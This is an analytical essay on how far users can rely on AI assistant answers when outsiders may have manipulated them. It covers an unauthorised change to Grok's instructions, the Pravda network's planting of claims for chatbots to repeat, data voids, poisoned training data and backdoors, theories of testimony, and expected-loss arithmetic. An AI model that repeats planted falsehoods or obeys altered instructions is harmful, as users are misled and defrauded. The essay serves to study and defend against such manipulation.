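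The best-known case of manipulation from inside a provider involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It said the change had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor its answers around the clock.

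A large share of Grok's replies were probably manipulated for a few hours, and an audit in April or June would have missed it. xAI did not say how many replies were affected. People noticed because the new instruction made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If it had changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, users might have assumed the slant was how the model normally answered.

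### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that present themselves as news outlets. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, published a report on the network's influence on AI chatbots. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the report's main claim was that the network aims more to change what chatbots write than to persuade people directly. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

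Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used them to support a false claim.

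Alyukov and colleagues attributed the links to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover and where an assistant uses whatever it can find. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to questions about narrow details found in Pravda stories and hardly anywhere else. If the network had got its material into the models generally, the researchers reasoned, links to it should have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions.

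This is good evidence that few ordinary users would have seen the network's claims in April 2025, but it is weaker evidence against manipulation. Someone who publishes false stories on details that nobody else covers is deliberately filling a data void, and an assistant that repeats those stories serves that person's aim whether the model learned them in training or found them in a search. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may sometimes create these voids artificially. Links are also a poor test for influence through training data, which leaves no citation. The 5% figure would include answers influenced this way, but it can't show where the false claims came from.

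Counting links can also miss propaganda that a chatbot cites through another site. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. A tester with a list of Pravda's web addresses would have recorded an improvement. However, nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found in April came from Copilot, so the change may have been partial or temporary.

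The figures from 2026 have not settled the dispute. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of false claims in January. That figure doesn't measure manipulation alone, because the ten claims tested came from the news in general, and people also spread false claims that they believe. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, reported for NewsGuard that the Pravda network had grown to nearly 300 active sites, which published 6.3 million articles in 2025 repeating 115 false claims. In late April 2026, they asked the free version of Claude about ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods as typical users would. It repeated a falsehood in three of 20 answers, each time citing Russian state-affiliated media or Pravda sites.

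Marchl and colleagues called this a sharp increase, because in seven earlier audits Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of answers to similar questions. Three answers out of 20 are weak evidence for that, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The range would be wider still if it accounted for the 20 questions covering only ten claims. One of the citations is more telling than the count. Claude confirmed that the magazine *Le Point* had reported the illegal stay of 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers in France, but it cited a Pravda page, and *Le Point* had published no such report.

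A broader test in July 2026 gave a more reassuring result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and the remaining quarter included muddled answers with some accurate warnings. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, which supports the data void explanation. State-aligned sources also appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

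Google objected that questions of this kind are rare, and that objection is fair when estimating prevalence. Suppose that one news question in 1,000 concerns a story that a state has planted, and that assistants mishandle a quarter of those. Then one news answer in 4,000 is affected, although an audit limited to planted stories would produce a rate of 25%. The one in 1,000 is a made-up figure, because providers don't publish what people ask. Rare questions may together be more common than they sound. BGR cites Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 were ones nobody had made before. Most of those were probably new wordings of familiar questions, but some will have led into a data void.

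The same difficulty affects NewsGuard's audit of American election questions in September 2026, which Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes from *Politico*. Seven chatbots cited partisan websites posing as local newspapers in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that such a source was partisan. NewsGuard had based the questions on stories that 12 of these sites had covered, so the sites were bound to come up often. The audit also counted citations, and an answer that cites a partisan site for a candidate's date of birth may still be accurate.

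### How much error there is anyway

To judge what a wrong answer means, a user also has to know how often assistants are wrong when nobody is interfering. The largest comparison is a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. It involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. The broadcasters' journalists rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

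The broadcasters' 20% is the better figure to compare with manipulation, because an answer can have a significant issue without being false. It is four times the 5% of answers that supported a false claim when Alyukov and colleagues tested some of the same products in the same year, using questions chosen to bring out Kremlin falsehoods. The comparison is rough, since supporting one particular falsehood is a narrower failing than getting any important detail wrong. Some of the 20% could also come from planted material, which the journalists were not looking for. Even so, ordinary error was clearly a large problem in news answers. The assistants have changed a good deal since 2025, and the rates may have too.

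Error is common in shopping answers as well. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a study in which 86% of 220 shopping questions produced a recurring factual conflict. The testers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity each question five times, and the assistants' disagreements were mostly about prices and specifications. When two assistants give different prices for the same laptop, at least one may be wrong, but the price may also have changed or differ between shops. The study's publisher, Product.ai, sells a service that checks product claims, so it too had an interest in a high number. Still, a wrong screen size in an AI answer is much more likely to be a mistake than the result of manipulation.

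### Prevalence by kind of question

Nobody has measured manipulation on questions where no one gains from a false answer, such as how to convert a recipe, and there is little reason to expect much of it. The firmest figure is for login pages. In June 2026, one or two of every 100 answers about large banks and retailers contained malicious links. The rate may be higher for smaller companies, if small brands are as exposed here as they were in Podqi's test. In September 2026, about one in 20 answers about where to buy a brand's products recommended a risky site, and an unknown share of those recommendations resulted from manipulation.

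The evidence is poorest for the employee's question about a support number. Wrong numbers are common and fraudsters are certainly planting them, but no published figure shows how many of the wrong numbers fraudsters planted. The employee therefore can't estimate the risk as a percentage and has to reason from the fact that someone is trying. When a news question touches a planted story, up to a quarter of answers may fail. For most other news questions, ordinary error is the greater worry. Recommendations of software, investments or health services are an obvious target, as Microsoft's list shows, but the rate of manipulation there is also unknown. Where manipulation is rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false unless it is very accurate.

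All these figures leave out manipulation that produces no recognisable falsehood, such as a secretly paid recommendation of a decent boiler, or an answer that omits a competitor or a side effect. Testers also tend to use new accounts, which have no planted notes in their memory. They cannot see the files that a company's private assistant reads, and they are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by chance. If an operator tells the system to favour certain products slightly, and the answers read well, people may never have a reason to check how often it happens.

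## Deciding whether trust in an automated source is justified

The employee can't put a percentage on the risk that a fraudster planted the support number, but still has to decide whether to dial it. People have long faced the same difficulty in deciding whether to believe one another. Most of what anyone knows about distant places or past events comes from what other people say, or testimony. Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs before believing it.

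### The dispute over testimony

Thomas Reid argued in the eighteenth century that listeners may believe what people say unless they have a reason for doubt, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge have defended similar views more recently. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, quotes Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, which says that people are entitled to accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. They need no evidence about the speaker. The main argument for this view is that nobody has personally checked enough reports to show that people are generally reliable. If listeners needed such proof, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything they were told.

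David Hume and, more recently, Elizabeth Fricker held that a listener needs positive reasons to believe what a speaker says. Hume thought testimony was indispensable (Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018), but that its authority comes from our experience of how often reports turn out to be true. In "Against Gullibility" (1994), Fricker argued that listeners should assess whether a speaker is sincere and competent. The first argument for such requirements listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* is that speakers can deceive. Goldman doubts that the requirement is as hard to meet as its critics suppose. A small child hears people talk mostly about things the child can also see, such as a toy under the piano, and so may gather good evidence that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

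On Burge's view, an employee who has never heard of planted numbers may be justified in believing the assistant, even if a fraudster answers the call. On Fricker's view, the employee needs some reason to think that the assistant gets telephone numbers right, and a year of well-drafted letters doesn't provide one. The many wrong numbers in Seer Interactive's test suggest that better evidence would not help much. Once the employee has read about planted numbers, the two views nearly agree, because the entitlement Burge describes also ends when the employee has good reason for doubt.

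It is also unclear whether Burge's principle covers an assistant. He reasoned that intelligible speech normally comes from a rational being, and that rational beings normally tell the truth. But an assistant produces intelligible text from whatever it has read. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes public claims as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. The employee got the telephone number through such a chain, and one of the speakers in it may be a fraudster the employee doesn't know exists.

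### Reasons to doubt the source

In philosophy, a defeater is a reason that removes the justification for a belief. If the supplier's latest invoice shows a different number, the employee has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the assistant's number is wrong. If the employee learns instead that the assistant took the number from a forum where anyone can post, the employee has an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason to believe the number without being evidence that it is wrong.

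In an example from Goldman, a man sits in his parked car with his eyes closed while someone describes the make and colour of passing cars. He is justified in believing the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The next car may still be a red Ford, but the speaker's word is no longer a reason to think so. Manipulation usually raises this kind of doubt because users seldom have the true answer to compare with the false one. The employee then has to find the number another way, and it may turn out to match the one the assistant gave.

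### When the possibility of manipulation is a reason for doubt

The strictest rule, doubting any answer that someone could have manipulated, leads to general scepticism because every check the employee might make is open to the same doubt. Someone could also have forged the invoice, hacked the supplier's website or bribed the switchboard operator. Even the news reports that made the employee suspicious could have been manipulated. The rule is also useless for making decisions, because the employee still has to call somebody but would have to doubt the invoice and the forum post equally.

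A more moderate rule is to doubt an answer only when there is evidence of manipulation. This avoids scepticism and fits the way people treat one another. But manipulation is hidden by definition, so a successful attack leaves the user with no evidence of it. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if evidence would probably have turned up, which is unlikely with a poisoned training set. The rule also seems to favour people who avoid the news, since they have less evidence of fraud than people who read it. Many philosophers address this by counting evidence that a person ought to have had, although how much an ordinary user ought to know about attacks on AI is debatable.

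A third rule is to consider whether manipulation could easily have happened. It comes from work on knowledge by Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, which *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) applied to machine learning. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, or more exactly, if it is true in all the nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. On this account, only safe beliefs can be knowledge. Someone who sees 8:14 on a stopped clock when the time happens to be 8:14 has a true belief, and a justified one, since clocks are usually right. But the belief is not safe, because looking a minute later would have produced a false one.

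Suppose an assistant gives an employee a supplier's genuine support number, but a fraudster's page was one place lower in the search results. If the ranking had shifted slightly, the employee would have believed a false number, so the employee was lucky to be right and did not know the number. A test of whether the employee could easily have been wrong has to cover whatever number the assistant would have given, because the belief that this particular number is the supplier's would still be true in every nearby situation in which the employee held it. By contrast, a wrong recipe conversion planted by a stranger is a remote possibility, because nobody gains from it.

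The safety condition explains why the same assistant can deserve belief on one question and not on another, and it doesn't require proof of an attack. However, users can't inspect nearby possibilities directly, so they have to judge them from what they know about who would gain, who could change the sources, and whether anyone has done something similar. The possibility of manipulation becomes an undercutting defeater when a user has reason to think that it could easily have happened. The campaigns against 374 brands give the employee such a reason, even if the supplier is not on the list.

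### Whether a good record is enough

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a different standard, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that researchers are still justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too. They also require researchers to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

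An adversary can weaken four grounds for trusting an automated source. Verification establishes that a program correctly carries out its design, but an assistant can do that while faithfully summarising a fraudster's page. Validation compares results with the world, but only for the cases tested, so it can miss an attack that affects other cases. Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree, but different assistants may agree because they read the same planted page. Finally, experts often accept a simulation's result because it falls within the range they expected, but a telephone number has no expected range. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, acknowledge that adversarial attacks make all four problematic and that robustness analysis may have to continue for as long as the system is in use.

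An attacker who chooses when an assistant fails can also weaken what looks like the strongest reason to trust a well-used one, its history of successes. Poisoning a single customer's espresso would hardly change the coffee machine's record, and an attacker may likewise leave an assistant's good answers alone until a false one would be profitable. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) holds that reliability is more than a track record. It is a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases. The employee's question falls within several ranges, including questions in general, questions about support numbers, and perhaps questions whose answers a fraudster has planted. The assistant's reliability differs for each, and the employee can't tell whether the last one applies.

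Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, raised the related objection that a few very serious errors can make an algorithm unreliable even if they barely affect its average performance. For example, a face recognition system with an excellent record might wrongly place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replied that some such errors are bad luck and don't make the system unreliable. He proposed running the algorithm again under similar conditions to tell these errors from systematic faults. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck.

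An error that recurs when the question is repeated is good evidence of a fault, but a planted number may appear in only some runs. If it appears in one run out of five, someone who sees it once and asks again has an 80% chance of getting a different answer, and could wrongly conclude that the first was an accident.

Another of Durán's proposals applies better to manipulation. He treats reliability as conditional on circumstances, so a person who can recognise a barn on a clear day should suspend judgement in fog. A user could likewise stop trusting the support phone numbers an assistant gives while fraudsters are planting false ones, and keep trusting its recipe conversions. However, people can see fog, and the user may not know that the numbers are being planted. Durán also asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty, which no theory of knowledge can supply. That is a fair reply to someone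 who rejects a system over one bad error. It does not help the employee, who does not need certainty but does need to know whether this question is one of the exceptions.

Vandenburgh's standard is stricter. He argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and he doubts that a high success rate is enough for that. He compares relying on a success rate to a court case in which the only evidence against a bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. He also thinks that we should not trust a person who says what they know 90% of the time and deliberately makes things up the other 10%. A compromised system closely resembles that person. But requiring knowledge for every action seems too strict. Someone choosing a film, for example, can reasonably follow a recommendation that is right nine times out of ten.

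Schmidt and Blatt get closer to how people decide because they require reliability of the whole process by which a person reaches a belief, including how that person interprets the output. An employee who checks the assistant's phone number against an old invoice may therefore be using a reliable process, while a colleague who dials it immediately is not, although both read the same reply. They also think the required reliability rises with the stakes. This is disputed, because some philosophers hold that practical consequences affect what a person should do but not what that person is justified in believing.

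### Choosing between sources

If the assistant's number differs from the one on an old invoice, the employee has to choose between two sources. Goldman described five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

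The arguments an AI system gives are of little use in deciding whether to trust it. A novice who can't judge an argument's content might still notice that only one of two experts answers every objection, but Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge. This warning applies to language models, which write smoothly whether or not their sources are honest.

Agreement helps only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. He showed this with probabilities. If X and Y both assert a claim H, then Y's agreement adds support in proportion to this ratio:

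P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)

Suppose the employee starts with even odds that a number is genuine, and an assistant is four times as likely to give that number if it is genuine as if it is false. The answer raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second assistant that is equally good and uses separate sources raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second assistant merely repeats the page that the first one read, it would give the same number whether or not the number was genuine, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Perfect agreement among obscure pages might even lower the odds, because a fraud campaign repeats one number everywhere, while legitimate directories often list different ones.

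Appraisals by qualified people still have some value. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users can't assess a computer system themselves and should be able to rely on certifiers, institutions that examine systems against public standards. A certifier could use evidence from technical tests to report how an assistant chooses its sources and how well it resists planted text, but it can't vouch for pages published after its examination.

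Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because even a novice can verify some expert claims later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. With manipulated answers, verification often comes too late or never happens. The employee discovers that the number was false after reading out the account details, and someone who buys a decent boiler on a secretly paid recommendation may never find out about the payment.

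Evidence about interests holds up best. Goldman cites a finding that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An assistant's user doesn't know most of the people whose interests matter, but can still ask whether anyone would profit from a false answer. This favours the invoice, at least if the company has already paid it and dealt with the supplier without trouble.

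*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* expresses doubt that novices reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing experts. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every available expert may have interests that conflict with the listener's, or when the listener can't tell which ones do. A shopper comparing recommendations from several assistants may well be in that position. The employee is better off because the question about the telephone number has a correct answer, which the supplier can confirm.

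### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Some philosophers would object that the employee never trusted the assistant. In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished mere reliance from trust, which involves depending on another person's goodwill and can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

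*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this kind of distinction to argue that AI can't be trusted, because it has no emotions or motives towards the user and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. AI does meet some definitions of trust, which require only a rational expectation of good performance, but Ryan considers that a form of reliance. He adds that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise argues that diagnostic systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

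One reply is that trust has two parts. Vandenburgh accepts that trust may have a moral side but addresses only whether people should believe a system's outputs. He imagines an algorithm built to maximise a hospital's profit that happens to give sound diagnoses. Its users could believe the diagnoses without assuming any goodwill. Another reply is that users can trust the people behind the system, who do have motives and can betray that trust. A survey that Durán co-wrote describes the debate as a search for an "extra factor" that turns reliance into trust, and covers both opponents and advocates of trusting AI.

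Ryan may be right about the ordinary meaning of "trust", but an employee deciding whether to dial a number from the assistant needs the same evidence whether they trust it or merely rely on it. His point about responsibility matters more when someone has manipulated an answer, because saying that the AI made a mistake leaves out the fraudster who planted the number and the companies that failed to stop it.

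### Where inspection stops

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the programmer Ken Thompson also concluded that trust should rest on the people behind a system, after showing how little can be learned from inspecting software. He described altering a compiler, the program that translates source code into the instructions a machine runs. Whenever the altered compiler translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the source code, leaving nothing there for an inspector to find, and each new compiler would still contain them.

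Thompson noted that he could have hidden the trap at a lower level, even in the hardware, where it would be harder to find. Inspecting an AI answer also means relying on things that haven't been inspected. A reader who opens the cited page has to trust the browser that displays it. A hospital can confirm that its copy of a model matches the developer's original, but it still has to trust the developer, who may have trained the model on poisoned text. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where such a chain of reliable processes ends.

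Inspection can still be useful. David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure to Thompson's attack in his doctoral dissertation. The inspector translates the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the source again, and compares the final program with the suspect one. The trap shows up as a difference unless the second compiler contains it too. The safety condition also suggests that an inspector can reasonably stop at a layer that nobody with a motive could easily have changed. Lower layers are harder to inspect, but most are also harder to attack. Someone running a fraudulent call centre, for example, is unlikely to have altered the employee's processor.

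### Conditions for justified reliance

A user is justified in relying on an automated answer if these conditions hold:

- The user has some reason to think that the system usually answers this kind of question correctly. Followers of Reid and Burge would dispute this if the assistant's answers count as testimony, since they allow belief without such a reason.
- The user has no unanswered reason to doubt the source. Both sides of the testimony debate accept this, but they may disagree about whether it includes doubts that the user ought to have had.
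- Nobody who would gain from a false answer could easily have altered it, or else an independent check, one that the same person could not also have altered, supports it. This is the most disputed condition, because a reliabilist may settle for a high enough success rate. The support number fails it until the employee has made such a check.
- The answer is reliable enough for what is at stake. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what a person is justified in believing, but much less about whether they affect what it is reasonable to do.

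## Working out how far to rely on an answer

How reliable an answer needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong one would do, and simple arithmetic can relate the two. The inputs in the telephone example are all illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities the employee would need for the support number. But some of the results hold for almost any realistic inputs, and they show which estimates deserve the most thought.

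### Accuracy when some answers are manipulated

Take one kind of question, such as requests for a company's support number. Let m be the prevalence of manipulation, a the accuracy of the clean answers, and b the accuracy of the manipulated ones. Then:

accuracy = (1 − m)a + mb

Suppose a, the accuracy of unmanipulated answers, is 0.95 and b, the accuracy of manipulated ones, is 0.10. A manipulated answer can still be true, so b need not be zero. If m, the share of answers that are manipulated, is 2%, close to the rate Netcraft found for login pages, overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.933. If m is 30%, as it might be for a question under heavy attack, overall accuracy is 0.695. Each percentage point added to m lowers overall accuracy by 0.85 percentage points, because a − b = 0.85.

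An average over all questions hides this when attackers target only a few of them. Suppose they target one question in 100 and manipulate 30% of the answers to it. Average accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.7%, but anyone who asks the targeted question gets a correct answer only 69.5% of the time. In a test of 1,000 questions, the attack would remove two or three correct answers, too few to notice because chance alone typically moves the score by about seven. Real risks are also uneven, as with the smaller brands in the shopping test that Landymore described, so a user should estimate m for the narrowest kind of question that the evidence allows.

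Whether 0.933 or 0.695 is good enough depends on the alternative. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) considered a user who can either do a task herself, with certain success, or pay an AI agent that may fail. If success is worth r, her own effort costs e and the agent's fee is c, she should use the agent when its chance of success is above 1 − (e − c)/r. For a task worth $100 that would cost her $40 of effort or a $10 fee, the threshold is 70%, so an accuracy of 0.933 is well above it and 0.695 is just below. This rule assumes that a failure costs her only the fee and the value of the finished task, so it doesn't suit the employee, who could lose far more by ringing a fraudster than by getting no phone number.

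### Adding the losses

Let E be the cost of an ordinary wrong answer and F the cost of a wrong answer that someone planted. The expected loss per answer is:

expected loss = (1 − m)(1 − a)E + m(1 − b)F

For the telephone example, let E be $5, the value of a few wasted minutes. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes such a case, in which the two assistants gave customers of pharmacies and other businesses a Spanish engineer's personal number. The engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. The customers presumably lost little. The engineer lost time too, but the formula counts only the user's losses.

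Let F be $500. Couch-Friedman reports that scammers are cheating travellers out of thousands of dollars, but some callers will become suspicious and hang up, which lowers the average loss. If one caller in nine lost $4,500, the amount charged to Marcia Hannon's card, and the others lost nothing, the average would be $500.

With m at 2%, 4.9% of all answers are ordinary errors (0.98 × 0.05) and 1.8% are planted falsehoods (0.02 × 0.90). Manipulation therefore causes about 27% of the wrong answers (0.018 of 0.067). Averaged over all answers, ordinary errors cost 24.5 cents per answer and planted falsehoods cost $9.00, so manipulation causes about 97% of the expected loss of $9.245 per answer.

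| Share of answers manipulated | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers due to manipulation | Expected loss per answer | Share of loss due to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0 | $0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 94.9% | 2% | $0.70 | 64% |
| 2% | 93.3% | 27% | $9.25 | 97% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 89% | $135.18 | 99.9% |

*All inputs are illustrative: a = 0.95, b = 0.10, E = $5 and F = $500.*

With these costs, manipulation accounts for more than half of the expected loss once it affects more than about one answer in 1,800. No published test of support numbers comes close to ruling out a rate that low, which would require checking about 5,400 answers and finding none manipulated.

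Reducing ordinary errors, the usual way to improve an assistant, barely lowers the expected loss here. Halving the ordinary error rate, so that a rises from 0.95 to 0.975, increases accuracy from 93.3% to 95.8% but reduces the expected loss by only 12 cents. If the prevalence of manipulation is halved instead, accuracy rises by less than one point, but the expected loss falls from $9.25 to $4.75. A buyer who compares two assistants by their accuracy scores could easily choose the one with the higher expected loss.

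The 2% need not be a known rate. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that fraudsters are targeting the supplier, and that 20% of the answers would then be false leads, should use the same m of 2% for a single question. For an organisation that asks many times, the two situations are quite different. Suppose a company's staff look up the number 1,000 times. If m is known to be 2%, they lose about $9,245 in total. If it is either 0 or 20%, they have a 90% chance of losing about $250 and a 10% chance of losing about $90,200. The average is the same, but a company that could absorb $9,000 might not survive the larger loss. (It would probably notice the fraud before the thousandth call, but perhaps not before the twentieth.)

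The cost of a planted number also depends on what the caller does. If the employee calls only to ask about opening hours and intends to pay nothing and give no details, reaching the fraudster might cost $10 of time and annoyance. With the same assistant and the same 2%, the expected loss is then about 43 cents. An employee can therefore rely on the number for one purpose but not another, as long as the person who answers can't talk them into changing the purpose of the call.

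### What a good record proves

How far a year of good answers shows the assistant to be safe depends on the kind of manipulation the employee is trying to rule out. Suppose that a clean assistant is right 95% of the time, and that a saboteur would make it wrong in a random half of its answers. The probability of ten correct answers in a row is about 0.60 (0.95^10) for the clean assistant and about 0.00098 (0.5^10) for the sabotaged one, so the sabotaged assistant is only about 0.0016 times as likely to produce them. If the employee initially put the chance of sabotage at 1%, the ten answers reduce it to about 1 in 60,000.

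Suppose the saboteur falsifies only support numbers, and the ten answers were about other things. Both assistants would have produced the record with probability 0.60, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of a saboteur stays at 1%, however many such answers are added.

Correct answers on the targeted subject are weaker evidence against manipulation than one might expect. If a planted number appears in one reply out of five, ten correct replies to that question multiply the odds of manipulation by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. That is still useful evidence, though far weaker than the 0.0016, and it covers only the time before the tenth reply.

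An answer also belongs in the record only if the user found out whether it was right. Camara and Dupuis, two economists who studied expert advice, pointed out that whether people can judge a recommendation often depends on what they did in response. If Sarah advises Jamal not to invest in Rajeev's start-up and nobody else funds it, Jamal will never learn whether the advice was good. Similarly, if an assistant steers a shopper away from a good shop, the shopper has nothing to compare with the purchase made elsewhere. An answer that went unchallenged is equally likely to have come from a clean system as from a compromised one, so it adds nothing to the record.

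### An adviser who waits for a bigger decision

Economists have studied a harder case, in which an adviser gives true answers in order to build up the record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants and tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round, the adviser sends a message, and the listener acts on it and then learns whether it was true. The stakes vary between rounds. The listener can judge the adviser only by conduct, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while.

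Suppose a lie today would earn the enemy $20 but expose him, and a decision worth $2,000 to him is coming next month. If telling the truth today gives him a 90% chance of being believed then, waiting is worth $1,800, so he tells the truth now and saves the lie for next month. Sobel called this cashing in on a reputation. German counter-intelligence did something similar in the Second World War after capturing part of the Soviet spy network known as the Red Orchestra. It kept transmitting to Moscow by radio and at first sent accurate information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at an important moment.

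If every enemy waits for high stakes before lying, a truthful record on small matters is no evidence of honesty. For example, if 20% of advisers are enemies, they still make up 20% of the advisers being heard after five truthful messages, because none has lied yet. If each enemy instead had an even chance of lying in every round, enemies would make up less than 1% of those left after five. In Sobel's model, the listener understands this and grows wary as the stakes rise. Enemies then gain less by waiting, so some lie earlier. A good record is therefore some evidence of honesty in the model, but it is weakest when the stakes are high, which is when the listener most wants to rely on it.

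Real people are less wary than the theory assumes. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had people play a game of this kind in which one early round counted for much more than the others. About a quarter of the time, the hostile senders told the truth until that round and then lied. This earned them more than any other strategy observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie were no more cautious in the important round. The players could see which round was important, but an employee who has used an assistant for small tasks all year may not notice when a question matters much more than usual.

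A common precaution is to begin with small matters and rely on the other party for larger ones as trust grows. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, give a good reason for this. In their game, the person receiving advice has the hidden motive and may misuse the advice, but the argument about stakes is similar. When the conflict of interest is large, the stakes should start low and grow, because the prospect of larger stakes gives a biased party a reason to behave well now. With the bias set at 1 in their model, each round's stakes are four times those of the round before. This works only if the person tempted to cheat wants the relationship to last, so it doesn't work on a fraudster who expects to speak to the employee only once.

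### Mistakes that give cover to lies

In Sobel's basic model the adviser knows the truth, so one false statement exposes an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to insiders and market gurus whose private information is unreliable. An honest guru will sometimes be wrong, and the public can't tell an honest mistake from a lie. Benabou and Laroque found that an opportunist can use this to manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

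Lying is harder to detect when honest analysts make more mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest analyst correctly predicts 95% of the time whether a share will rise or fall. An opportunist with equally good information says the opposite of what he believes one time in five, so he is wrong 23% of the time. One wrong prediction multiplies the odds that an analyst is the opportunist by 4.6 (0.23/0.05). If honest analysts are right only 70% of the time, the opportunist is wrong 38% of the time and an honest analyst 30%, so a wrong prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.27, and two correct predictions cancel that increase. An opportunist who kept lying at the same rate would probably be exposed eventually, but it would take roughly 13 times as many predictions as in the 95% case.

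AI assistants make enough ordinary mistakes to hide manipulation in the same way. If the assistant's accuracy, a, is 0.64 in the telephone example, as in Seer Interactive's test, and everything else stays the same, manipulation causes only 5% of the wrong numbers, compared with 27% when a is 0.95 and 65% when a is 0.99. Manipulation is therefore easier to detect in a more accurate assistant, because a wrong number from it is a stronger sign of manipulation.

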